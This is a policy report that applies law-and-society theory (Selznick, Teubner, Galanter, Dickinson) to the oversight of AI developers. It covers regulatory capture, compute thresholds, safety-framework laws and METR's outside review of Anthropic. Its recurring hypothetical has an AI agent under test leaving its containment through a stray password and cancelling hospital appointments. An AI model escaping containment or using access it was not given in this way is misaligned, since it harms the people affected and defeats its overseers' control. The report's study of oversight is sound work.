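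The clearest result was a change in land policy. At first the TVA bought broad strips of land around its reservoirs for use in conservation and public recreation. The agricultural group opposed public ownership of farmland, and the TVA cut its purchases to little more than the reservoirs required. The TVA also sided with the colleges against two other federal agencies, the Soil Conservation Service, which competed with the colleges to advise farmers, and the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers and tenants. The fertiliser programme favoured farmers who owned their land, and the region's Black land-grant colleges had no real part in it.

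In return, the colleges and the Farm Bureau defended the TVA in the valley and in Congress, which helped it keep its electricity programme. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, a talk given fifty years after the book came out, Selznick (2015) warned against letting cooptation compromise too many of an organisation's goals. This warning still allows an agency to give up a lesser goal to save a greater one. But the tenants who lost by the TVA's bargain had no part in making it, and the language of grass-roots democracy made the bargain harder to see.

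Later writers dispute how far cooptation explains the TVA's behaviour. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) criticises Selznick for explaining too much by the organisation's need to adapt and too little by struggles among the people who ran or fought it. Harcourt Morgan's career supports this objection. He believed in the colleges' methods before he became a TVA director, so some of what looks like the effect of outside pressure may have been Morgan doing what he thought best. Nancy Grant's *TVA and Black Americans* (1990) shows that the TVA discriminated in its own hiring and housing, and it kept Black families out of Norris, the model town it built. It may therefore have needed little persuasion to leave out the Black colleges. Land policy is better evidence of cooptation, because the TVA changed it after a group with a stake in it objected.

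The case covers one agency and mainly one of its programmes, so it cannot show how often participation ends this way. It does show why it matters who does an agency's work, as well as who sits on its committees. Consumer groups might hold half the seats on an AI agency's advisory committee, which would be formal cooptation if the committee had no influence. The agency would look balanced to anyone who counted only those seats, while engineers on loan from developers might be writing its tests.

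### Strong and weak legal orders

The TVA gave power to the colleges through agreements and appointments that the tenants could hardly challenge. According to Taekema, Krygier thinks officials can safely depart from formal rules and concentrate on policy and purpose where legal institutions are already strong and make such challenges possible. He considers this dangerous where the institutions and the legal profession are weak.

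Suppose two countries adopt the responsive version of the Larkfield rule, including the power to waive a fine for prompt disclosure. In the first country, the agency waives Larkfield's fine but refuses a waiver to a rival that disclosed just as quickly. The rival appeals, a judge asks the agency to explain the difference, and the agency must either give a good reason or change its decision. In the second country, the judge owes his post to the minister who asked for Larkfield's waiver, so lawyers advise the rival to hire a friend of the minister. Without an independent judge to check its decisions, the agency can sell waivers under the same rule.

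Krygier's word "safe" is too strong, because an agency can satisfy a court and still be captured. Strong legal institutions are better at preventing favouritism towards one company than at correcting a view the agency has learned from the whole industry.

A strong legal order can also barely constrain some agencies. The United States has old and powerful courts, but its AI testing centre seldom makes a binding decision that they could review. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can challenge a fine from the AI Office. Krygier's condition is therefore more useful when applied to each power an agency holds than to a whole country.

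Braithwaite is more hopeful about weak states. Governments in developing countries often cannot enforce all their laws, so they may have more to gain from persuasion and pressure by non-governmental organisations, which cost less than inspectors and trials. He also suggests letting whistleblowers prosecute their employers and keep a quarter of any penalty. Whistleblowers would need courts that hear their cases fairly. Braithwaite accepts that an agency needs some minimum capacity and a severe penalty in reserve, that non-governmental organisations tend to be weaker in developing countries, and that business can more easily corrupt poorly paid officials.

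Krygier's and Braithwaite's positions are closer than they appear, because Krygier worries about removing limits on officials, while most of Braithwaite's proposals add people who can watch officials and companies. For an AI agency in a weak legal order, publishing every incident report so that hospitals, journalists and rival developers could act on it would be much less risky than letting its officials decide whom to excuse.

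### Does the rule of law belong to one stage?

Krygier also argues that the 1978 book ties the rule of law to the institutions of autonomous law, whereas Selznick's other work treats it as an ideal that many kinds of institution can realise in different ways. Taekema thinks this criticism is unfair. She grants that Nonet and Selznick sometimes describe the rule of law as a system of institutions, but says they keep legality, the progressive reduction of arbitrariness, as the central ideal of responsive law as well. They write that it demands law capable of "reaching beyond formal regularity and procedural fairness to substantive justice". On her reading, the ideal restrains officials under autonomous law, and under responsive law it also requires them to achieve justice.

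The disagreement affects what an agency's critics can say. Suppose the agency in the Larkfield case follows every procedure, including hearing the hospital and giving its reasons, but still adopts a rule that leaves hospitals paying for developers' mistakes. Krygier regards the rule of law as one value among several and warns against claiming too much for it, so he could call the rule unjust without saying that the agency had acted unlawfully. On the broader view, the unjust result is itself a failure of legality. This gives the hospital a stronger argument, but it could also help an official who wanted to skip the hearing and claimed that the result would be just.

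Pichlak offers a way to keep the broader ideal without that danger, using the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's distinction between duty and aspiration. An agency has a duty to act within the law, which each of its actions either meets or fails to meet. It can also aspire to be less arbitrary and to reason more openly with the public, and can succeed to varying degrees. Pursuing the aspiration does not justify breaching the duty, so an official could not excuse a missing hearing by pointing to a good result. An agency that held the hearing could still fall short of the ideal. Pichlak, writing during Poland's disputes over the authority of law, concludes that responsive law enriches the standards of autonomous law rather than rejecting them.

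Taekema ends close to this position, although she sounds less confident. She treats justice and the rule of law as distinct but connected ideals, and notes that the values behind them can conflict. For example, an agency that revises its rules after every consultation becomes more participatory but less predictable. She once hoped that careful attention to each problem and its context would settle such conflicts, but now doubts it because people experience the same situation differently. When observers had to judge whether the rule of law was under threat in Hungary, Poland and Romania, they relied on a specific institution, the independence of judges. She concludes that conserving the institutions and principles that have worked well enough may be the best anyone can do.

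### What survives Feeley's criticism

None of these warnings depends on law developing in stages. Feeley was right that Nonet and Selznick gave little evidence for a sequence. *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, a critique of Teubner, adds that such theories usually carry a normative agenda, and that responsive law is no exception. The subtitle of the 1978 book, "Toward Responsive Law", is therefore best read as a recommendation. But Krygier claims that responsive law depends on safeguards from autonomous law, which could be true even in a country where the two had appeared together, or where responsive law had never appeared.

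The lack of politics is a more serious weakness, because people want to apply the theory to agencies. Feeley called the book's analysis apolitical and suggested that it might work better as an account of political authority than of law, since people rarely see "the law" as a single institution but do see a national government that way. Selznick's earlier book provides much of the missing politics by showing which groups wanted something from the TVA, how they got it, and what the TVA received in exchange. An AI agency that answers to ministers and relies on the goodwill of companies has more in common with the TVA than with the judges who supplied most of the 1978 book's examples.

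Feeley's complaint that Nonet and Selznick confuse symbols with practice also still holds, and it limits the use of their three types. He asks how they would classify the US Supreme Court's decisions under Earl Warren on the rights of the accused. These might be autonomous law, because they concern procedure, or responsive law, because they pursue an ideal of how a civilised society treats the accused. Feeley recommends the approach of the political scientist Murray Edelman, who studied the tangible benefits of an official action separately from its meaning to the public, whom it may arouse or simply placate. Classifying a public consultation on AI incidents as "responsive" would not establish whether it gave hospitals a better rule or only made them feel heard while the rule stayed the same.

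### Five questions for an oversight body

The five questions below are original to this report. Nonet and Selznick did not turn their warnings into a test for agencies, and neither did their critics.

1. Does the body have a purpose it can hold against any party?
2. Does it give reasons for departing from its rules?
3. Are the participants balanced?
4. Can outsiders review its decisions?
5. Has it ever refused its government or its industry?

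The questions are a way to judge a body by the ideals it is supposed to serve. Krygier calls this "clinical assessment", and Taekema distinguishes it from moral judgement in general. Someone who thinks governments should leave AI alone could still use the questions to judge whether an agency is doing its job with integrity.

A purpose passes the first question if it would rule out something a powerful party might want. To identify the purpose, a reviewer can start with the agency's founding statute or decree, then check for later changes to its name, tasks or leadership. Boin and colleagues warn of mission creep, in which an organisation takes on new ambitions that distract it from its original aims. A government may properly give an agency a new purpose, but it matters whether a legislature debated the change or the government announced it without telling the agency first. An agency with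 a firm purpose can still behave badly. Boin and colleagues point out that the FBI broadly meets Selznick's criteria for an institution, even though its practices in the later decades of J. Edgar Hoover's leadership were questionable and in some cases illegal.

Reasons matter most when officials use their discretion, and responsive law gives them more of it. Those reasons should be specific enough to commit the agency in later cases. A reason such as "Larkfield cooperated fully" could justify almost any decision. If the agency instead writes that "Larkfield reported within a day and had fixed the fault before anyone asked," the next developer knows what it must do to get a waiver, and a rival that did the same can complain if it does not get one.

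The TVA shows why a list of participants is not enough to judge balance. It is more useful to know who saw the drafts, who had paid staff to read them, where the agency's own experts used to work, and which requests the agency adopted. Balance does not require equal numbers, since one hospital association with a full-time engineer may influence a rule more than ten patients' groups that receive a 300-page draft a week before the deadline. An agency also should not ignore a good technical point because a developer made it.

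Outside review can come from a court, an auditor, a parliamentary committee, or independent researchers with enough access to repeat a test. The FBI's history is a reason to review even agencies with good reputations. Boin and colleagues observe that trusted institutions get less scrutiny and more forgiveness, which helps them survive mistakes but could also help them hide some. Reviewers also need to be independent, or the agency will be in the same position as the one in Krygier's weak legal order.

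The question about refusal is there because of Feeley. An agency can publish a fine purpose, careful reasons and a balanced list of participants without ever disappointing anyone powerful. Only its conduct under pressure will show whether it can refuse powerful people. The best evidence is a refusal that made the agency lose something, such as money, access to models or a minister's support. But a lack of public refusals is hard to interpret, because a young agency may not yet have faced an improper demand, and officials often turn such demands down in private. A dramatic refusal over a minor matter may be a performance, and an agency that always refused everyone would be rigid.

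Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because some safeguards depend on others. If nobody outside an agency can review its decisions, informed critics may never challenge its published reasons, and participants who lose an argument unfairly have no way to appeal. On Krygier's reasoning, an agency should therefore publish its reasons and allow outside review before it gives its officials wider discretion. The questions also have to account for a body's powers. The British institute cannot forbid a company to release a model, so for the institute a refusal might mean publishing a test result that the company or a minister wanted withheld.

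## The case for fixed rules and distance from industry

Krygier would let officials loosen their rules once courts and lawyers are strong enough to check them. A more cautious view is that AI oversight should stay close to autonomous law even then, with general rules that seldom change, little discretion for officials, and strict limits on their contact with companies. Companies have much more reason to lobby an official who can bend a rule for a good reason than one who cannot.

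Some people who hold this view think governments regulate technology too much. Others think governments have been far too soft on technology companies.

### General law before special rules

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technology rarely needs new law. In Dickinson's account, people first delight in a new technology and then fear it, and legislators respond to the fear with detailed rules that age badly. When passenger lifts were new, American courts mostly dealt with accidents under ordinary negligence law, which requires reasonable care. Legislatures then added special statutes. Many states banned anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Some of these rules were silly, but others covered ropes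 and brakes and may well have saved lives.

Dickinson then argues that general law already covers most of what AI does. ChatGPT once stated falsely that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can apply even though no person wrote that statement, because the test is whether the defendant published a false statement and was at fault. A company can be at fault for a careless design or for leaving an error uncorrected. When the cause of an accident is hidden inside a machine, a court can sometimes presume carelessness from the type of accident. One American court let claims against Toyota over sudden acceleration go ahead even though the claimants' expert could not identify the software bug.

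The hospital in the Larkfield case could likewise sue for negligence without any AI statute. But the incident did no lasting harm, so the hospital has little to sue for. If it does not sue, no court hears of the incident and other developers never learn about the stray password. A reporting duty is meant to cover near misses like this one, which seldom reach court.

Dickinson's next premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much of the knowledge a central planner needs exists only in pieces, scattered among people dealing with particular circumstances. To regulate driverless cars well, legislators would have to know how the sensors work and how much risk people in different places would accept for convenience. Dickinson thinks nobody can collect the knowledge about risk, because people often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. Judges also lack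 knowledge, but they rule on a dispute that has already happened, after hearing both sides, and Dickinson expects their mistakes to do less damage.

He concludes that developers should not need permission in advance, and that the law should step in once a technology demonstrably causes harm. The EU has chosen differently. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before their release. Waiting for harm makes sense when the company responsible can pay for it, but much less sense when the damages from an accident would exceed everything the developer owns.

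### How special rules invite capture

Dickinson thinks rules written for one technology are especially easy to capture. The officials who write them generally lack technical expertise, and even those who have it do not know how companies use their systems day to day. So they ask the companies, which tend to recommend their own existing practices. A smaller rival with a different design then has to pay to change it. Voters could object, but each has little at stake, while the companies have a great deal. Fast-moving technology makes this worse because officials' knowledge soon goes out of date. An agency that revises its list of AI incidents every year, for example, has to ask Larkfield for help each time.

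Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had funded a privacy ballot initiative, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. In his account, companies tried to shape the bill rather than block it, and large firms could afford compliance more easily than small ones. When a new agency took over enforcement, the big companies commented on its draft rules, funded white papers and hired former officials.

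This is good evidence that industry changed the law, but weaker evidence that the change hurt the public. Dickinson says the law expanded users' rights, and he declines to claim that the version voters preferred would have been good policy. He also thinks regulators should keep listening to industry.

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, sees a similar danger in sincere campaigners. It calls them "Baptists", after the churchgoers who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction while bootleggers supported the same bans for profit. Campaigners persuade lawmakers that a new technology needs controls, and lobbyists then shape the details to suit industry. This is a problem for tripartism, because a patients' group could win a new reporting rule and find that Larkfield had written most of its definitions.

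Enforcement discretion adds a further risk, because no agency can pursue every violation and officials may choose cases for political reasons or to help their careers. Dickinson's case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. It punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to certain computers, and a later amendment extended it to practically every machine on the internet. Prosecutors could then argue that an employee who broke an office computer policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

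The case supports Dickinson's distrust of prosecutors more than his trust in general wording. Congress had aimed the statute at one technology, but much of the harm came from its vague language, and the courts took 35 years to settle what it meant. General rules limit officials only if a court soon decides how far those rules reach.

### More regulation, less contact

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, share Dickinson's fear of industry influence but want stronger regulation. They catalogued the ways news reports show AI companies influencing the rules, and concluded that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency. They take several remedies from research on the tobacco industry, including separating public from private interests, setting binding rules for contact between government and industry, and protecting academic research from undue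 company influence. They also suggest that participants in regulatory processes should declare conflicts of interest.

They object to consortia that set standards without other interested parties, and they support civil society groups that advise on standards, but they do not ask governments to exclude companies from standard-setting. They also accept that democratic regulators should attend to an industry's concerns. They therefore want companies further away and the public closer, whereas autonomous law would keep both at the same distance.

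Tobacco control is an example of binding rules on contact with industry. An international treaty that took effect in 2005 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, and its guidelines advise officials to deal with companies only when strictly necessary. An AI agency could similarly require two officials to attend every meeting with Larkfield and publish a note of it within a week, and bar both from taking a job with a developer for two years. But "strictly necessary" would cover far more meetings for an AI agency, because it usually cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, while a health ministry can establish that smoking kills without a cigarette maker's help.

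Dickinson would protect the public by creating fewer regulatory powers for companies to capture, while Birhane and colleagues would keep the powers and restrict companies' access to the people who hold them. If Birhane and colleagues are right that weak enforcement is already a large part of the problem, Dickinson's approach would give companies much of what they lobby for.

Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Against AI Half Measures*, also want more regulation, including clear limits on how companies design and use AI and outright bans, the firmest kind of fixed rule, on the most dangerous systems. They argue that industry has repeatedly turned audits, assessments and certifications into box-ticking exercises. A ban is harder to weaken in this way because a company cannot comply by filling in a form. However, they also propose broader duties of loyalty and care, which courts would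 have to interpret.

### A threshold in computing power

Fixed rules go stale, and the best-known example in AI is the threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. Such thresholds appeal to people who distrust regulators' discretion, because a developer can work out in advance whether its model will cross the line, and an official can check the calculation without forming an opinion about the company.

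A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

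That is a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3 with comparatively little further training. In mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. R1 gains some of its ability by computing for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not count. A lower threshold would have caught R1, but also weaker models trained less efficiently.

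President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so the American threshold was never updated. European legislators expected their threshold to become outdated, and the Act they adopted in 2024 lets the Commission change it, subject to a veto by Parliament or the member states' governments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using listed criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. These provisions make the rule more accurate, but they bring back the discretion and the conversations with developers that a fixed number was supposed to avoid.

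### Repeat players under neutral rules

The other main objection is that formal procedure favours the powerful even when everyone follows the rules. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, starts by dividing litigants according to how often they use the courts. A "one-shotter", such as an accident victim, goes to court once, and the result may matter enormously to them. A "repeat player", such as an insurance company, has many similar cases, little at stake in any one of them, and enough money to plan for the long run.

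Experience gives the repeat player several advantages. It writes the contracts, keeps the right records, already employs specialists and gets to know court staff. Galanter quotes a study of debt collection in which a court clerk tended to believe creditors over debtors because he saw the creditors' representatives regularly. A repeat player can also take more risks. An accident victim who might lose everything at trial may accept a low offer, while the insurer can risk losing some cases if its strategy works across hundreds.

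Larkfield's most important advantage is that it can settle cases to avoid rulings that would hurt it later. Suppose it expects fifty more claims like the hospital's, each for £100,000, and hospitals would win half of them under current law. If a court ruled that developers are liable whenever an agent uses a stray password, hospitals would win 80 per cent, which would cost Larkfield an extra £1.5 million (50 × 0.3 × £100,000). Larkfield should therefore settle any case it is likely to lose, even for £300,000. The hospital has only one claim and no reason to care about the next fifty, so it takes the money.

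When another hospital sues on weak facts, Larkfield should refuse to settle. A ruling that cut hospitals' chances of winning to 20 per cent would save Larkfield £1.5 million, so it can sensibly spend £400,000 fighting a £100,000 claim. After some years, most decided cases will favour developers, even if every judge is impartial. Galanter cites a similar pattern in disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers, where a manufacturer might spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000.

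This is a serious problem for Dickinson's plan to let courts adapt the law case by case, because courts cannot develop the law from disputes that settle. The disputes he cites include a motorcyclist's claim against General Motors over a self-driving car, a claim against Tesla over a fatal crash on Autopilot, and the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Meta's AI had defamed him. General Motors settled in 2018, Tesla in 2024 and Meta in 2025, so no court decided who was liable. Three cases are weak evidence, though, and the companies may have wanted to avoid publicity rather than a precedent.

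Galanter presented the argument as conjecture, and it fits AI developers imperfectly. A developer's stakes are not always low, because a single copyright claim over training data could threaten the whole company. Galanter acknowledges that judges' own views and legal traditions also shape the law.

Galanter thought the same analysis would apply to rulemaking, and gave the example of parking regulations near a pier. The shipping company and the dockers were always there, while visitors came once, and the rules came to suit the permanent users. AI developers are just as permanent. They also learn from experience which words will matter in practice. Larkfield might accept a preamble about patient safety and save its effort for the definition of a "security control". But poorer groups can become repeat players too. Galanter quotes a lobbyist for the women's movement: "The most threatening thing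 I can say is that we'll be back."

### What defenders of fixed rules can answer

Defenders of fixed rules can draw on part of Galanter's argument. One of the repeat player's advantages is friendly relations with officials, which help most where officials have discretion. A simple rule also reduces the value of expertise. The hospital needs little more than a calendar to prove that Larkfield missed a 72-hour deadline, but it might need an expert witness to prove that an incident fell within a rule's purpose. This favours the clear limits that Hartzog and colleagues recommend over Dickinson's broad standards, if someone has the money and motive to enforce those limits.

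The defenders' best answer to the problem of outdated rules is that legislators amend them in public, while officials often exercise discretion out of public view. Anyone can read an outdated definition and see what it leaves out. Dickinson points out that agencies rely on internal guidelines and informal habits, so outsiders can hardly tell whether an agency treats similar companies alike.

The EU has already tried public amendment. Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, two years before it takes full effect, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated since publication. Birhane and colleagues had already cited reports that the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call to "simplify" the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act still overregulates and the changes were mostly cosmetic. Public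 amendment does not prevent industry influence, but it gave both sides a text to criticise.

Fixed rules have a smaller advantage over discretion if officials have to publish their reasons, as they do in the responsive version of the Larkfield rule. A journalist can follow one amendment through a parliament, but would have to read hundreds of waiver decisions to notice that an agency was favouring one company. The advantage also depends on who can change the rule. Biden's threshold was fixed and public, but a new president removed it by executive order.

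A regulator that keeps its distance from industry still gets less information. The AI Office can use its legal powers to obtain some of what it would otherwise miss, but a developer that resented the British institute's contact rules could stop sharing models. A government that wants such an institute to keep its distance would first need to give it powers to obtain models and documents.

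## The case for supervising companies' own procedures

A regulator that keeps its distance from developers has trouble finding out what their models can do. Legislators could change what officials need to know by requiring each developer to set up its own safety procedures, publish them and let outsiders check that it follows them. Officials would then supervise the procedures and leave most technical decisions to the company. This approach is based on the theory of reflexive law, which the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner proposed as a further type of law alongside Nonet and Selznick's three.

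### Two kinds of law inside responsive law

Teubner argued in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* that responsive law combines law that aims at results with law that only organises how people take part in decisions and govern themselves, and that the two may be incompatible. Suppose developers and hospitals negotiate a security standard they both accept, but accidents continue. An agency that aims at results has to overrule the standard, while one that aims at self-government has to leave it alone. Nonet and Selznick saw a single movement towards purpose and participation, but Teubner thought there were two movements and that one of them would stall.

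He distinguished three kinds of law. Formal law, which is close to autonomous law, consists of precise general rules that define where people may act as they like. The state uses substantive law to achieve particular results and correct market outcomes. Reflexive law sets who takes part in a decision, what procedure they follow and what powers they have, but leaves the decision itself to them.

Teubner's example is a dispute over a contract. Under formal law, a court checks only whether the contract meets general conditions, such as a "meeting of the minds", and ignores its social effects. Under substantive law, legislatures and courts set or change the contract's terms. Under reflexive law, legislators try to equalise the parties' bargaining power and make them take account of harm to others. Within those limits, the parties may agree to any terms they want.

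Suppose Larkfield sells a hospital a booking assistant, and a clause in the contract makes the hospital pay for the assistant's mistakes. A court applying formal law would enforce the clause if both sides had validly agreed to the contract. A substantive statute might ban the clause. A reflexive statute might let hospitals bargain as a group, require Larkfield to show them its test results, and then allow whatever terms the two sides agreed on, even the same clause in exchange for a lower price.

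Teubner expected the reflexive part of responsive law to last, for reasons he took from two German theorists. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that economic and social life is too complex for the state to manage in detail. He also argued that a government that takes responsibility for results needs public support for them, but citizens no longer share the ultimate beliefs that might justify those results. They may still accept a decision if they think the procedure was fair. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that modern society has split into specialised systems, such as the economy, science and politics, each with its own way of working. On this view, a law that imposes goals on one of these systems tends to fail or to damage it. Teubner thought this had happened in schools and welfare services.

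A company therefore has to restrain itself, and the law can make sure it has the internal procedures to do so. Teubner wanted organisations to be "sensitive to the outside effects" of pursuing their own aims. He cared less about equal power or wider participation for their own sake. At Larkfield, this might mean a safety committee that hears complaints from hospitals and can delay a release.

Habermas's point about complexity applies well to AI. Dickinson took a similar premise from Hayek but used it to argue for leaving more to the courts, while Teubner wanted legislators to redesign how companies make decisions.

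The prediction itself is weaker. Teubner called it a hypothesis that rested on "highly speculative (and debatable)" assumptions and needed strong empirical testing. Legislators have continued to regulate results since 1983, as the recall power in the EU's AI Act shows. Parker's more modest claim, that law needs both elements because either one alone is "impractical or dangerous", fits this better. She would have public debate set the values and the people they apply to work out as much of the detail as they can.

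### State laws on safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks used to be voluntary, but two American states now require them from the largest developers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and use outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The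 state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

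Both statutes are only partly reflexive. The computing threshold is a fixed rule, and the definition of a catastrophic risk reflects a public judgment about which results matter. But the developer decides which risks are acceptable and which precautions to take, and the state holds the developer to what it wrote.

Holding companies to their own procedures can work better than a fixed list of accidents. If Larkfield's framework promises that agents under test cannot reach the internet, the attorney general could act when one reaches a hospital, even though nobody had anticipated a password in a public file. The reporting duty in SB 53 is less helpful here because it covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. Larkfield would probably not have to report two hundred cancelled appointments that staff restored the next day.

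The obvious weakness is that a company can avoid breaking promises by making vague ones. If Larkfield writes that it "takes appropriate measures to contain agents", the attorney general will find it hard to prove a violation. A more careful developer that promises to disconnect every test machine takes on more legal risk by being precise. California limits this problem by listing the topics a framework must cover, but a company can cover a topic without committing to much.

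A published framework also doesn't show what engineers do. Parker points out that staff in a chemical company may interpret its environmental and safety programme in conflicting ways, and that the programme competes with the company's other management systems. To learn whether Larkfield follows its framework, an outsider has to look inside the company. The EU has gone some way towards requiring this. Under its code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk are to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026).

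### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is an unusually well-documented test of such outside review. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, sometimes critically. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought was weak evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

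The terms of these reviews varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its results.

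METR used its wider access to study whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, who worked from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive permission to try those models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

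Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about this.

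Press coverage of the finding left out some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and many important parts of research are hard to specify. A researcher may now set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for a training run, or find that the idea was bad.

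Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a respectable reason, since a report meant to reduce risk should not help every developer move faster. But a company that wanted to protect its commercial position would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing the evidence it could and could not discuss. Similarly, SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from the documents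 it requires, but the developer must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. At Anthropic, however, no independent person decided whether each redaction was necessary.

Even so, the public learned something it could not have learned from the company's own reports. Brinsa recounts that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version of its report, the company was less sure and called a higher figure plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it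 plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR's review of Anthropic is good evidence that outsiders with access can correct a company's account of itself, but weaker evidence that other companies would accept the same correction. Anthropic invited METR in, and a developer with more to hide might not have done so or might have chosen a friendlier reviewer. The redactions also limited what rival experts could add. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would have helped to have more people examine it.

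### Private verifiers

Governments could make outside review compulsory without doing it themselves. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The state would, in Teubner's terms, regulate the regulators by setting the outcomes they must achieve, and it could revoke the licence of any that failed. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes.

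Fathom, an American organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, presented a related idea to congressional staff in December 2025. Its *Congressional Briefing* describes a marketplace that would tie assurance providers' work to "democratically-rooted outcomes" and reward them for rigour and for improving their methods.

Competition between verifiers may weaken checks if developers want an easy pass. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, pays a verifier £2 million a year and will switch to another if the verifier is strict. The government rechecks one in ten of the verifier's certificates and will revoke its licence, worth £30 million in future profits, if it finds that a certificate was too generous. If rechecks catch every bad certificate they cover, leniency costs the verifier an expected £3 million (0.1 × £30 million), so it does better to be strict and lose Larkfield's business.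 If officials notice only half of the bad certificates they recheck, the expected cost falls to £1.5 million, and the verifier does better to be lenient.

The government could restore the incentive by rechecking one certificate in five. But it would then need more technical staff, and the shortage of such staff was a reason for using private verifiers. Outcomes are also hard to measure when the aim is to prevent rare disasters, because a verifier that has approved ten dangerous models may have the same clean record as one that has approved ten safe ones.

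### A clearinghouse to assign evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own verifiers. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh complain that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies have picked. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also test some models, but most published claims do come from developers.

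One proposal is for Congress to create a federal clearinghouse, under direct government oversight, with authority over firms that audit AI. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, use the money to support new auditing firms, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would go further than American company law, which requires publicly traded companies to use auditors registered with a supervised national board but lets them choose which one to hire.

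If verifiers were assigned and Larkfield could not switch, being lenient would no longer protect the £2 million contract, so even a small chance of losing the licence should be enough to keep the verifier strict. Each auditor would have less reason to please any one company, but the clearinghouse would still have a reason to please the industry, because its fee is voluntary. If its auditors became unpopular with developers, several could leave at once and stop paying. A compulsory fee would remove most of that pressure.

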